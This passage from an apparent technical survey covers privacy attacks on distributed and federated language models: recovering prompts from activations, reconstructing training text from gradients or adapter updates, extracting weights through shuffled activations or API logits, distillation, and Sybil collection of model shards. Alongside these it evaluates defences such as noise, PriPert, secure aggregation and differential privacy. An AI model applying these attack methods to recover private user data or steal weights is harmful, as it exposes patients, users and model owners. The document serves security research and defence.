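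Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, offer an attacker without the weights another way in. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so many private models are modified versions of public ones. The attacker first checks whether the target is derived from a model she knows. If it is, she trains a substitute and attacks that with methods that require the weights. If not, she treats activations as a foreign language and trains a translation model on activations from her own queries. On prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the translation attack reached a score of 81.6 out of 100 for matching tokens. (The score, called F1, combines the share of recovered tokens that are right with the share of original tokens recovered.)

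### Searching for embeddings that fit

Fan and Wang's attack, ActInv, requires the attacker to know the model's weights. In their set-up, the user's device runs the first five layers and sends the activations to a server. The attacker is the server's owner, who is honest but curious and knows every weight, including those on the device, as a company serving its own model would.

Let F stand for the layers on the user's device and h for the activations that reach the server. The attacker looks for embeddings x that minimise

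Dist(F(x), h).

She starts with x set to the embeddings of random tokens, one for each position, and runs it through F. She then measures the cosine distance between the result and h, which depends on the vectors' directions but not their lengths. She uses gradients to adjust every number in x to reduce the distance, repeating this 2,000 times. Finally, she replaces each vector in x with the nearest entry in the model's embedding table and reads off the tokens. Attackers can use the same kind of search to recover training text from gradients.

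The search moves through the continuous space of embeddings instead of trying out tokens along the way, which lets it adjust the whole prompt at once. Most points in this space correspond to no token.

Fan and Wang tested ActInv on general questions averaging 36 tokens and on medical questions averaging 112. For six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, at least 99.7% of the tokens ActInv produced were correct (precision), and it recovered at least 98.4% of the original tokens (recall). The Falcon3 models, with 1 to 10 billion parameters, were slightly more resistant. Precision on the general questions was 95.7% for the smallest and 99.3% for the largest, so the largest model gave users less protection than the smallest.

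They also compared ActInv with earlier attacks on Qwen3-8B. ActInv recovered 99.5% of the tokens, while an attack by Qu and colleagues, which uses a second language model to help choose tokens, recovered 98.5%. ActInv took 7.2 minutes per prompt on a single consumer graphics card. SipIt was as accurate as ActInv but slower, taking 4.9 minutes on prompts cut to a tenth of their length, compared with 0.8 minutes for ActInv. According to Fan and Wang's analysis, SipIt's computing time grows with the cube of the prompt's length and ActInv's with the square.

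The injectivity theorem does not guarantee that ActInv recovers prompts exactly, although Fan and Wang say it does. The theorem is about sequences of tokens, whereas ActInv searches among embeddings that need not belong to any token, and two different sets of embeddings could give almost the same activations. Słowikowski and Majewski saw something similar in their own search on GPT-2, which sometimes settled on an embedding that matched the activation well but lay closest to the wrong token. ActInv's accuracy is still a strong experimental finding.

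### Depth, length and the last layer

Dong and colleagues found that adjusting embeddings directly can recover prompts from shallow layers but can fail for deep ones, where the gradients become too large to be useful. For deep layers, they restrict the search to combinations of a set of basis vectors for the embedding space, which leaves fewer numbers to adjust. This method recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters, with an F1 score of 86.9. This is a single example, but it shows that a long prompt can be recovered even from the middle of a model.

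Słowikowski and Majewski recovered prompts from last-layer activations, though only in the smallest version of GPT-2 and with prompts of ten tokens. Their attack recovers one token at a time. It adjusts an embedding until the output matches the known activation, then runs the tokens nearest to that embedding through the model and accepts the first that reproduces the activation. With 1,000 adjustments and up to 2,000 candidate tokens, it recovered 66.9% of prompts without error. With 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5% but took 27.5 seconds per token. SipIt is much faster and made no errors on the same kind of prompt, so the study is more useful for what it shows about failures.

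Most errors involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. The attack recovered content words almost perfectly, and these are usually the words a user wants to hide. The attacker can also tell whether the attack has succeeded by checking the remaining mismatch in the activations, which was around 10⁻¹¹ when every token was right. After a wrong token, the mismatch rose sharply and kept growing until it was about ten orders of magnitude larger by the end of the prompt.

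Recovering a prompt is much harder for an attacker who sees only the model's written answer. In tests by Ye and colleagues, an earlier method that works from the answer alone recovered 4% of users' prompts exactly.

A user could keep more layers on her own device so that the attacker has only deeper activations to work from. Fan and Wang tested this on the smallest Qwen3 model. They set half the numbers in each activation to zero, because the attack was otherwise too successful for differences to show. With two layers on the device, ActInv recovered 98.9% of the tokens in the general questions and 99.6% in the medical questions. With seven layers, it recovered 69.8% and 75.8%. Fan and Wang suggest that each layer discards some information and also makes the search more difficult. For unaltered activations, the injectivity theorem rules out the loss of information.

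Making a prompt longer does little to protect it. ActInv did as well on the medical questions as on general ones a third as long, although longer prompts take more computing time. Lack of knowledge limits attackers most. An attacker who lacks the weights and can make only a few queries does badly in deep layers, but this doesn't protect users of a public model, because its weights are available to anyone.

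### Random noise and deleted numbers

A user's device can alter the activations before sending them, most simply by adding random noise to every number. Fan and Wang judged the effect on the model's usefulness by having GPT-4o grade its answers from 0 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, relevance, clarity and style.

On the smallest Qwen3 model, noise of strength 0.1 barely hindered ActInv, which still had a precision of 94.5%, while the average grade of the model's answers fell to 2.64, from 3.16 with negligible noise. At strength 1, the attack's precision dropped to 3.6%, but the grade fell to 0.54, which means the answers were useless. Fan and Wang increased the noise tenfold at each step, so a strength between 0.1 and 1 may be a better compromise. On the smallest Falcon3 model, noise of strength 1 also made the answers useless, with a grade of 0.53, but the attack's precision was still 78.7%.

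Sparsification sets the smallest numbers in each activation to zero. When Fan and Wang zeroed half the numbers on the smallest Qwen3 model, ActInv's precision on the general questions was still 92.9%. Zeroing 70% reduced it to 69.6%, with an average grade of 1.84.

Differential privacy relates the amount of noise to a formal privacy guarantee. Luo and colleagues tested Split-and-Denoise, a scheme by Mai and colleagues in which the user's device adds noise to the token embeddings before they enter the model. The scheme uses a version of differential privacy that depends on the distance between embeddings. If two tokens' embeddings are a distance d apart, no noisy vector is more than e^(ηd) times as likely to come from one token as from the other. A smaller η means more noise and a stronger guarantee.

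With η at 100, the accuracy of Luo and colleagues' best-equipped attacker on GPT-2's early activations fell from 99.7% to 4.8%. The model's output also degenerated into repeated fragments such as "The", and its similarity in meaning to the normal output was 0.24, where anything below 0.5 counts as poor. With η at 500, the attacker's accuracy was 7.3% and the similarity was 0.28. The formal guarantee was weak even at η = 100, the stronger setting, because two tokens just 0.1 apart could differ in likelihood by a factor of 22,000. GPT-2 had been trained only on clean embeddings, however, so a model trained with noise might perform better.

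Dong and colleagues tried four defences: rounding the activations to fewer bits, deleting numbers at random, adding noise to the embeddings, and adding noise under differential privacy. None of them stopped the attack that works without the weights unless the defence also badly damaged the model's answers.

Luo and colleagues suggest a defence that doesn't alter the activations. A coordinator could collect prompts of equal length from many users and submit them in a shuffled order, so that an attacker couldn't match her own texts to their activations to train a classifier. This might work for large batches of requests that can wait, but not in Petals, where each user controls a client and needs answers immediately. It also wouldn't hinder an attacker who knows the weights, because she doesn't need a classifier.

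### Choosing what to distort

Random noise is inefficient because some changes to an activation confuse an attacker much more than others. Suppose the user adds noise δ to a layer's output. An attacker who works backwards from the noisy output arrives at an input that is wrong by some amount Δ. For small changes,

δ ≈ ΔJ,

where J, the Jacobian matrix, describes how strongly each output number responds to each input number. If the output responds to an input change in some direction at only a tenth of its size, one unit of noise there misleads the attacker by ten units. Noise in a direction with a strong response misleads her much less.

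Fan and Wang calculated this amplification for individual parts of several models. In one part of the smallest Qwen3 model, it was about 0.9 for random noise and 2.4 for noise in the direction that is amplified most. Amplification was low in the activation functions, the non-linear steps that many researchers had expected to make inversion difficult. Removing these steps makes the model produce gibberish.

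Their check on the measure is less convincing. They reasoned that bypassing a part with high amplification should help the attacker, so amplification and attack success should rise together. But the correlations they report are all negative, from −0.59 to −0.81.

PriPert, the defence built on this idea, is designed to make Δ as large as possible while keeping δ within a fixed budget. Deleting numbers worked better than adding small amounts of noise in the most damaging directions. In the recommended version, the device uses gradients to decide which numbers to keep and sets the others to zero. Ordinary sparsification deletes the same share of numbers but always chooses the smallest. The results below are for Qwen3-30B on the general questions, with quality again graded from 0 to 4, but only on accuracy and completeness.

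| Share of numbers deleted | Attack precision, ordinary sparsification | Answer quality, ordinary sparsification | Attack precision, PriPert | Answer quality, PriPert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.95% | 3.51 | 92.7% | 3.75 |
| 30% | 99.1% | 2.73 | 74.0% | 3.33 |
| 50% | 97.4% | 1.95 | 47.8% | 2.73 |
| 70% | 82.9% | 1.78 | 26.3% | 2.46 |
| 90% | 45.8% | 1.47 | 19.5% | 2.17 |

PriPert is better on both counts at every level. Fan and Wang recommend deleting about half the numbers, but answer quality is then a full point lower than when 10% are deleted, and the attacker still gets almost half the user's tokens right. In one example at this setting, the prompt was a question about why some people enjoy being scared by horror films or roller coasters. The attacker's version was mostly nonsense, but it contained "enjoy the sensation", "scared" and "roller coast", which is enough to guess the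 subject.

Protection also varies between models and kinds of text. On the smallest Falcon3 model, with half the numbers deleted, the attack had a precision of 58.5% and the answers had an average grade of 1.19. Medical questions were harder to protect than general ones. Fan and Wang explain that specialist terms have few close neighbours among the embeddings, so an attacker can identify them even from a poor reconstruction. PriPert took 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on a powerful graphics card, compared with about one second for the simpler defences, and it is meant for much slower devices, such as phones.

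Fan and Wang prove that, for a large enough budget, an attacker who reconstructs an embedding and picks the nearest token will pick the wrong one, but the proof doesn't cover every attack. ActInv adapts only partly to PriPert. Fan and Wang argue that it already adapts because cosine distance ignores zeros, but the calculation also divides by the length of the candidate's whole vector, including the numbers in deleted positions, so even the correct prompt no longer matches perfectly.

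PriPert does not change the numbers it keeps, so a better-adapted attacker would compare only those. If she knew the weights, she could test tokens one position at a time, and the right token should match those numbers exactly. Deleting 90% of a GPT-2 activation of 1,280 numbers leaves 128, which should be more than enough to distinguish 50,257 tokens. Fan and Wang tested PriPert against ActInv and three earlier attacks, but they ran SipIt, which tests tokens one position at a time, only against random noise. Until someone tries such an attack on PriPert, its figures are best read as its performance against attackers who have not adapted to it.

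### A limit on what noise can achieve

*No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proves that some conflict between privacy and usefulness is unavoidable in a related setting. The user can access a model only through a company's commercial interface. Her software adds random noise to the embeddings of her prompt, converts the noisy embeddings back into words and sends the altered prompt. The company answers it correctly but also tries to guess the original, using everything it knows, including the model and the fact that the user randomises her prompts.

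Let L be the privacy leakage, the extent to which the company can work out the original prompt, and let U be the loss of usefulness compared with an unaltered prompt. The theorem states that

aL + bU ≥ c,

where a and b are weights and c is a constant greater than zero that depends on the problem. L and U therefore can't both be zero. If the company learns nothing, the answers must get worse by at least some fixed amount.

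How much this matters depends on the size of c. If c is small, a user might get good privacy for a barely noticeable loss, so the theorem doesn't explain why noise has done so badly in experiments. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to split inference, where the user sends altered activations without turning them back into words. Zhang and colleagues leave out encryption and secure multi-party computation because both need the provider's cooperation, and the user they consider has only the commercial interface.

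## Recovering training text from shared updates

In federated fine-tuning, the letters and activations stay on each hospital's machines, and the server receives only updates. The server can often reconstruct the letters from these updates, because a layer's gradient is computed from that layer's inputs.

### Why an update contains its inputs

Most of a language model's parameters belong to linear layers. A linear layer takes a vector x for each token and multiplies it by a weight matrix W to give y = xW. During training, the program also computes an error signal δ for each token, which describes how the model's error would change with each number in y. The weight in row j and column k affects the error only by multiplying the input xⱼ on its way to the output yₖ, so its gradient is xⱼδₖ. For N tokens, the gradient of the whole matrix is

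G = x₁ᵀδ₁ + x₂ᵀδ₂ + … + x_Nᵀδ_N,

where each term is a table containing every product of an input number and an error number.

Suppose there is one token, with x = (2, 1, 3) and δ = (1, −2). The two columns of G are (2, 1, 3) and (−4, −2, −6), both multiples of x. If the layer has a bias (a vector it adds to its output), the bias gradient is δ. Dividing the first column by the first number in δ then gives x exactly.

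With more tokens, each column of G is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so the columns lie in the space that the inputs span. (If the layer is written as y = Wx, the inputs span the rows instead.) *DAGER* (2024), by Petrov and colleagues, shows that every input also lies in the column space of G if there are fewer tokens than numbers in each vector and the tokens' error signals are linearly independent. A random vector lies in that space with probability zero, so an attacker who knows the embedding table can look up any token and test whether it was in the training text. The vectors in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 have 4,096 numbers, enough for about 200 sentences of 20 tokens.

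### From guessing to exact recovery

The first attacks matched gradients instead of using this test. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu and colleagues started with a random input, computed its gradient and adjusted the input until the gradient matched the victim's. This method, called gradient inversion, worked well on images because pixels can be changed by small amounts, but it was harder to apply to text because words can't be changed that way. TAG (Deng and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to language models. LAMP (Balunović and colleagues, 2022) alternated small adjustments with changes to whole tokens and used a language model to favour plausible sentences.

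DAGER, an attack by Petrov and colleagues, tests every token in the vocabulary against the gradient of one matrix in the first attention layer. For a batch of 32 sentences totaling 391 tokens, this test reduced the possible opening tokens in GPT-2 from about 50,000 to fewer than 300. DAGER then ran the remaining candidates through the first layer and repeated the test on the second layer's gradient, which left exactly the 32 correct openings. Because GPT-2 is decoder-only, DAGER can extend each sentence one token at a time in the same way.

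*DAGER* compares the three text attacks by ROUGE-1, which measures overlap in single words and reaches 100 when every word is right. TAG scored 7, LAMP 73 and DAGER 100 on single short sentences from a linguistics collection, with GPT-2 as the model. With eight sentences in the batch, TAG scored 5, LAMP 9 and DAGER 100.

The length of a model's vectors limits how much text DAGER can recover, so larger models leak more. With 128 sentences per batch, DAGER scored between 98.2 and 99.7 on Llama-2, but between 0 and 30 on GPT-2, whose vectors have only 768 numbers. In a single experiment with a longer text, it recovered all 512 tokens from GPT-2's gradient.

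Hospitals often train for many steps before sending an update, so the server sees the total change in the parameters instead of one gradient. This protected the text only a little. After GPT-2 had trained on 16 sentences ten times, in groups of four, DAGER still scored 95.4 for recovering them.

### Noisy gradients and large batches

DAGER's test needs precise gradients, because even slight noise moves the correct embeddings out of the column space. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the test with a search. It adjusts an embedding until the resulting activations in the first 15 layers are as close as possible to the spaces found in the gradients, then picks the nearest token. On Google's Gemma-3 with 4 billion parameters and texts of 16 tokens, it scored 98.8 for a single text and 92.2 for a batch of eight.

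With gradients stored in a 16-bit format, TIGER's score for four texts fell only from 99.1 to 94.5, while DAGER's fell to zero. *DAGER* reports scores above 99 for two Llama models at 16 bits, so its failure here may depend on the particular 16-bit format or on the attack's settings.

With large batches, the attacker must also work out which words belong to the same sentence. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) first assembles many candidate sentences and computes the gradient each would have produced. It picks the candidate whose gradient best matches the observed one, subtracts its contribution, and repeats with the remainder until it has as many sentences as the batch contained. In one batch of four film reviews, DAGER produced the same sentence twice, while SOMP recovered both originals. Li and Li tested GPT-2, GPT-J and Qwen3-8B on inputs of up to 512 tokens. They report recovering meaningful text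 from batches of 128, but they don't guarantee exact recovery.

### Why adapters do not prevent the leak

Adapters make updates much smaller, and some researchers expected them to leak less. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) reports that one kind of attack, published by Gao and colleagues in 2025, does fail because it needs the gradient of the embedding table, which LoRA leaves fixed.

LoRA also weakens DAGER. If the adapter has rank 8, the gradient of the matrix that receives the inputs has only eight columns, which span at most eight dimensions. That is too few to contain the embeddings of a 20-token sentence. *DAGER* reports scores of 94 to 95 with LoRA on Llama-2, but at rank 256, which it describes as standard for that model. Sami and colleagues put the usual range at 1 to 64. At those ranks, a server that observes only one matrix can apply DAGER's test to very little text.

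A different design, the bottleneck adapter, leaks more. It passes each vector through a narrow layer with a bias, applies an activation function and expands the result. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) divide each neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient, as in the one-token example above, to get a mixture of the inputs that activated the neuron. They use the mixtures from one adapter, directly after the embedding layer, to find which tokens occurred. They then build candidate sentences from those tokens, discard the ungrammatical ones and test the rest against the gradient of a later adapter.

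On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack recovered batches of 128 sentences with a score of 100 on all three test collections. On GPT-2 Large, it succeeded with batches of 32 but scored 0 on two of the collections with batches of 64. Chen and colleagues show that the number of recoverable tokens cannot exceed the number of neurons in the narrow layer. Their adapters were unusually vulnerable because this layer was half as wide as the model's vectors, and the attack did worse with narrower layers. They also used only the first two layers of each model.

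### A server that alters the model

An honest-but-curious server can carry out all these attacks. A malicious server can also choose the parameters it sends out so that each update contains the text in an easily readable form.

Sami and colleagues designed such an attack for LoRA. The server changes both the base model and the adapter before sending them to the victim. It makes the early layers pass the embeddings on unchanged and labels each embedding by adding a very large number at a place that depends on the token's position. It sets the adapter so that each column of the adapter's gradient gives one labelled token far more weight than the others. The server can then subtract the label to recover that token's embedding.

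A rank-4 adapter reveals four tokens this way, but a model has adapters in many layers, and the server can make each layer reveal different positions. With four layers, Sami and colleagues recovered 16-token texts almost perfectly from RoBERTa and the smaller version of BERT, two encoder models. The attack recovered at least 97.8% of tokens from batches of eight texts and 42 to 52% from batches of 64. Recovery also fell for longer texts.

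The altered model is useless for its official task, so a hospital that checked its accuracy would notice. But the attack might already have succeeded by then, because it needs only one round and federated training usually runs unattended. If the base model is public, hospitals can defend against this version of the attack by downloading the model from its publisher and comparing its hash. They would still have to accept new adapter parameters from the server in every round.

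### Hiding single updates with secure aggregation

The server needs only the sum of the updates to improve the model. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz et al., 2017) describes secure aggregation, in which each pair of participants agrees on a random mask. One adds the mask to their update and the other subtracts it from theirs.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have the updates 5, 7 and 9. A and B share the mask 4, A and C share −2, and B and C share 6. The hospital that comes first in the alphabet adds the mask:

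| Hospital | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 4 + (−2) | 7 |
| B | 7 | − 4 + 6 | 9 |
| C | 9 | − (−2) − 6 | 5 |
| Sum | 21 | 0 | 21 |

Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel and the server gets the correct sum. In practice, the hospitals convert their updates to whole numbers and draw the masks from a large fixed range, such as 0 to 2³² − 1. Results outside the range wrap around to the other end, like the hours on a clock. Each masked number is then equally likely to be any value in the range, so a single message reveals nothing about the update.

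An update contains many thousands of numbers, and each needs its own mask. To avoid sending that many masks, each pair of hospitals agrees on a short key, much as two machines do in TLS, and both hospitals generate the same sequence of random numbers from it. For 100 hospitals, this means 4,950 keys.

If C loses its connection before sending its message, the server gets 7 + 9 = 16, although A and B's updates add up to 12. The extra 4 comes from the masks that A and B share with C. To prepare for dropouts, every hospital splits its secret key into shares at the start and gives one to each of the others. A set minimum number of hospitals can then combine their shares to reconstruct C's key, which the server uses to compute the two masks and remove them.

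This repair creates a new weakness. The server could receive C's message, claim that C had dropped out, and use the reconstructed masks to turn the 5 back into C's update of 9. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each hospital add a private mask and split the secret behind that one too. The other hospitals release only the shares of a hospital's key if it has dropped out, or only the shares of its private mask if it has finished. An honest hospital never releases both for the same participant.

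Participants can still undermine the protocol by colluding with the server. If B colludes, the server learns B's masks, 4 and 6, but the mask between A and C still protects their individual updates. If both B and C collude, nothing protects A's update. The server can arrange this through a Sybil attack, in which it fills a round with participants it controls. If enough of them hold shares, they can also reconstruct an honest hospital's secrets.

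Even without collusion, the sum can leak text. If every hospital takes one training step from the same model, the sum of their gradients has the same form as the gradient of one large batch. Three hospitals that each train on four 20-token sentences contribute 240 tokens in total. In a fully fine-tuned model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, that total meets DAGER's condition, so its test could work on the sum. Secure aggregation would then hide which hospital a sentence came from but might not hide the sentence. A hundred hospitals with 64 20-token sentences each would contribute 128,000 tokens, far too many for the test.

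Summing many updates gives less protection against a malicious server. *Panning for Gold in Federated Learning* (Chu et al., 2023) describes an attack that extracts chosen text however many updates are summed. A server could also send every hospital except one a model that produces gradients of zero, so that the sum equals the remaining hospital's update. Hospitals can detect this by comparing hashes of the models they receive before training.

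### Limiting what the sum reveals

Differential privacy covers what secure aggregation leaves exposed, because it limits how much any one record can affect the result. Let D and D′ be two collections of text that differ in one record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

In this formula, δ is a very small allowance for failure, unrelated to the error signals above. At ε = 1, adding or removing a letter can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance. At ε = 8, the factor is almost 3,000, so the theoretical guarantee is weak.

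The usual way to achieve this is the method in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016). The program computes a separate gradient for each record and clips any gradient longer than a limit C, shortening it to length C without changing its direction. With C = 1, for example, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The program then adds the clipped gradients together, so no record can change the sum by more than C. Finally, it adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ times C to every number in the sum. A larger σ, known as the noise multiplier, gives a smaller ε. Each training step increases ε, which weakens the guarantee.

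The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If each letter is a record, the guarantee is up to 50 times weaker for a patient with 50 letters. Hospitals can protect all of a patient's letters together, but this requires more noise for the same ε.

The protection also depends on who adds the noise. If the server adds it, a curious server has already seen the clean updates. Each hospital can add the full amount itself, but with 100 hospitals the noise in the sum is ten times as large as necessary. With secure aggregation, each hospital needs to add noise with only a tenth of the full standard deviation, because the server sees only the sum, where the combined noise reaches the full amount. The hospitals must trust one another to add their share.

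An advantage of adding noise to updates rather than activations is that training can average much of it away, since each record contributes only a little to the model. Adapters also help, because the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters, while the clipped gradient stays at most C long. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix from the beginning of the report, a rank-8 adapter has 256 times fewer parameters, so the noise is 16 times shorter. However, LoRA multiplies its two thin matrices together, so noise in one also multiplies noise in the other.

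### What the noise costs

Chen and colleagues measured how noise affects their attack on bottleneck adapters, using a clipping limit of 1. At a noise multiplier of 0.01, the model remained effective, but the attack still recovered practically everything. This is expected, since ε exceeds 5,000 after one step at that setting. At 1.5, recovery fell to about 15% on BERT and to zero on Qwen, and at 2 it was below 2% on every model. They report that noise strong enough to stop the attack made the model unusable. Their server adds the noise, so the figures apply to an outsider who sees only the noisy result.

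Gradient pruning, another defense, sets the smallest numbers in the update to zero and gives no formal guarantee. The attack recovered 60 to 65% of the text when 90% of the numbers were set to zero, and still recovered about a quarter at 99%.

Noise strong enough to protect the training text probably does not always ruin the model. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2022), Yu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large by training only a small set of added parameters. At ε = 6.7, the model reached 87.8% accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 90.2% without privacy. Their training set was very large and held in one place, which allowed large batches that reduce the effect of the noise. A few hospitals with small collections should expect a greater loss of accuracy, especially if each has to add the full noise itself.

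Kalikman and colleagues added noise without clipping, so their method gives no ε. Gemma's accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed until the standard deviation of the noise exceeded 0.01, and accuracy approached random guessing at 1. At 0.001, TIGER scored 71.1 on single texts but only 19.4 on batches of eight. They did not run the attack at 0.01, so some level of noise may stop it without harming the model.

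### The clients still receive the model

Secure aggregation and differential privacy both protect the hospitals' text, but they don't keep the model secret from the hospitals, because each hospital needs readable parameters to compute its next update. Summing the updates inside a TEE would hide them from the server's owner, but the hospitals would still receive the result.

Noise doesn't prevent someone from copying the model either. It limits what they can infer about a letter from the finished parameters, but a copy of the noisy model works as well for them as the original does for the hospitals.

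## How parameters are extracted, and how a shared model can be kept from being assembled

In federated training, every hospital receives the whole model. Pipeline systems such as Petals divide the model by layers, so each participant gets only a shard, but they can still copy it and try to collect the others. A user who never holds a shard can sometimes calculate parameters from the model's outputs, or train another model to imitate it.

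### Copying a shard

A machine's owner can copy the weights it computes with, unless the machine works under encryption or in protected hardware. If BLOOM were divided into eight equal shards, a copy of one shard would take up 44 gigabytes.

One shard is of little use by itself. Layers 11 to 20, for example, need activations that only layers 1 to 10 produce. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) says that recovering all the parameters is impractical for models with billions of them, but it mainly considers attackers who can only send prompts and read answers. It adds that distributed computing makes the problem of extraction worse, because it gives attackers access to more of a model's components.

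### Solving for weights

Anyone who knows enough inputs and outputs of a linear layer can calculate its weights. Suppose a layer with weight matrix W turns (1, 1) into (1, 4) and (1, 2) into (0, 7). The inputs differ by (0, 1) and the outputs by (−1, 3), so (−1, 3) is the second row of W. Subtracting it from (1, 4) gives the first row, (2, 1). In general, if the rows of X are the inputs and the rows of Y are the outputs, then

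Y = XW, and therefore W = X⁻¹Y.

A layer that takes in vectors of 4,096 numbers requires 4,096 linearly independent inputs, and a few long prompts could supply that many.

Users don't normally see a layer's input and output vectors, but some private inference systems reveal them. In these systems, the user's machine and the company's server compute jointly on encrypted or divided data, so that the server doesn't learn the prompt and the user doesn't learn the weights. The non-linear steps take 75 to 90% of the time, so some designers let the user's machine compute them on unencrypted activations, which makes the system tens of times faster. To protect the weights, the server first shuffles each activation vector, using a new random order for every request. A vector of 100 numbers has more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, so the user can't feasibly guess the right one.

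*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to extract the weights without guessing. The attacker sends the same prompt many times. Private-inference programs store fractions as whole numbers with a fixed precision, usually 18 binary digits. The common method of rounding after a multiplication adds a random error of one unit in the last digit, so each repetition produces almost the same activations, shuffled into a different order. If one vector is (0.87, −1.20, 0.31) and the next is (0.310004, 0.869996, −1.200004), the matching numbers are easy to pair. A standard matching algorithm pairs thousands of numbers at once.

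The attacker can then put all the vectors from one layer into a common order and solve for W. She doesn't know the true order, so the rows and columns of her matrix are rearranged, but the model's answers don't change because she uses the same order for the outputs of one layer and the inputs of the next. The near-identical inputs are a bigger difficulty. They give near-identical equations, so a small error can greatly distort the solution. Li and colleagues compensated by collecting 16 times as many vectors as the largest layer has dimensions.

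Li and colleagues tested the attack on two small models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2. It matched more than 98% of the numbers correctly and needed 32,768 requests for Pythia and about 49,000 for GPT-2, which they estimate would cost less than a dollar per model at commercial prices. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The original GPT-2 scored 21.11 and the stolen copy 47.92, but at most six minutes of further training brought the copy down to 21.15. The extracted weights become less accurate as models grow, and Li and colleagues didn't try the attack on a large one.

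The attack doesn't apply directly to Petals. The machines on either side of a server have access to the inputs and outputs of a whole block of layers. The block includes attention and normalisation, so no single matrix can describe it. The machines could train a substitute for the block, but they couldn't solve for its weights in one step.

An ordinary user can, however, learn something about a model's last layer. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, attacked the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the activation g has h numbers and the vocabulary has l entries, the scores are

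z = Wg,

where W has l rows and h columns. The vocabulary is much larger than h, but every score vector is a weighted sum of the same h columns. An attacker who collects more than h score vectors will find that only h of them are linearly independent. For Pythia-1.4B, the count stopped rising at 2,048, the model's true width. The same vectors reveal WG, where G is an unknown h by h matrix.

At the time, OpenAI's interface showed scores only for the most likely tokens but let users raise or lower the scores of up to 300 tokens of their choice. An attacker could raise a hidden token's score until it appeared, then subtract the increase. Carlini and colleagues extracted the full last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under 20 dollars. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they determined only the width and estimated that extracting the full layer would cost under 2,000 dollars. OpenAI and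 Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

Carlini and colleagues also proved that no one can determine G from the scores of a model with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. This is because the developer could multiply W by any invertible matrix, make a compensating change in the earlier layers, and get the same answers from the model. A defence for distributed models, described below, also relies on changing parameters in ways that leave the answers the same.

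### Training an imitation

An attacker can copy a model's abilities without obtaining its parameters by collecting its answers and training her own model on them, a method called distillation. Dividing the model among many machines doesn't prevent this, because the attacker uses only answers that the system is supposed to give her.

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, measured how much of a model's private skill an imitator can acquire. They trained a small Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on school mathematics, which raised its accuracy on a standard test from 4.0% to 44.6%. A copy of the untrained model that learned from the trained model's worked solutions acquired 96% of this gain. Copies that learned only from the trained model's next-token scores at each position in the test's prompts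 acquired 56% when they saw all the scores and 12% when they saw only the highest.

Companies often show users only the K highest scores, and Nie and colleagues calculated how much this hides. Each score corresponds to a weight, and a token's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. Let Z be the sum of the visible weights, w the smallest of them and n the number of hidden tokens. No hidden weight can exceed w, so the hidden tokens' combined probability lies somewhere between zero and

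nw / (Z + nw).

With 20 visible scores, this upper limit on the hidden total probability averaged 0.91 for the mathematics model, so an imitator would know very little about the full distribution. If the interface gives actual probabilities instead of relative scores, the imitator knows the hidden total exactly, and it averaged only 0.18. In both cases, the worked solutions pass on the skill almost completely, so hiding scores doesn't protect it.

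The experiment favoured the imitator, because teacher and student began as the same small model and differed in one skill. Copying a large model's broad abilities from a different starting point is harder. Zhao and colleagues mention continuing allegations that some developers have built competitive models this way at much lower cost, though others dispute particular claims.

### Why a jointly trained model might need to stay secret

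Most volunteer networks run public models, so they have no weights to protect. Pluralis Research, a company that works on decentralised training, wants participants to own the models they train. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) proposes that participants contribute computing power in exchange for credentials that give access to the finished model and that they can sell. He argues that payment attracts far more hardware than goodwill does. Bitcoin mining drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, while the 350,000 Nvidia H100 processors that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw 0.24 gigawatts. This compares only electricity use, and most mining hardware can't train a language model.

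The credentials would be worthless if someone could copy the model. A thief could run it more cheaply in a data centre than on scattered machines, and undercut the people who had paid to train it. Long therefore requires that extracting a usable version take any participant or group more computing power than training one from scratch. He calls a model with this property a Protocol Model, and the wider arrangement Protocol Learning. He also acknowledges the danger that no single party could switch such a model off.

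### Collecting shards by rejoining

An attacker with a few machines can't hold every shard of a large model at once, but can collect them all over time through a Sybil attack, by repeatedly copying a shard, leaving, and rejoining under another name.

Suppose the model has S stages, each a block of consecutive layers, and the network keeps R copies of each stage in case machines drop out. At every time step, it assigns machines to stages at random from a large pool, and the attacker owns a share p of that pool. The chance that she holds none of a stage's R copies during T steps is (1 − p)^(RT). Her chance of holding every stage at least once is therefore

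[1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S ≈ (pRT)^S.

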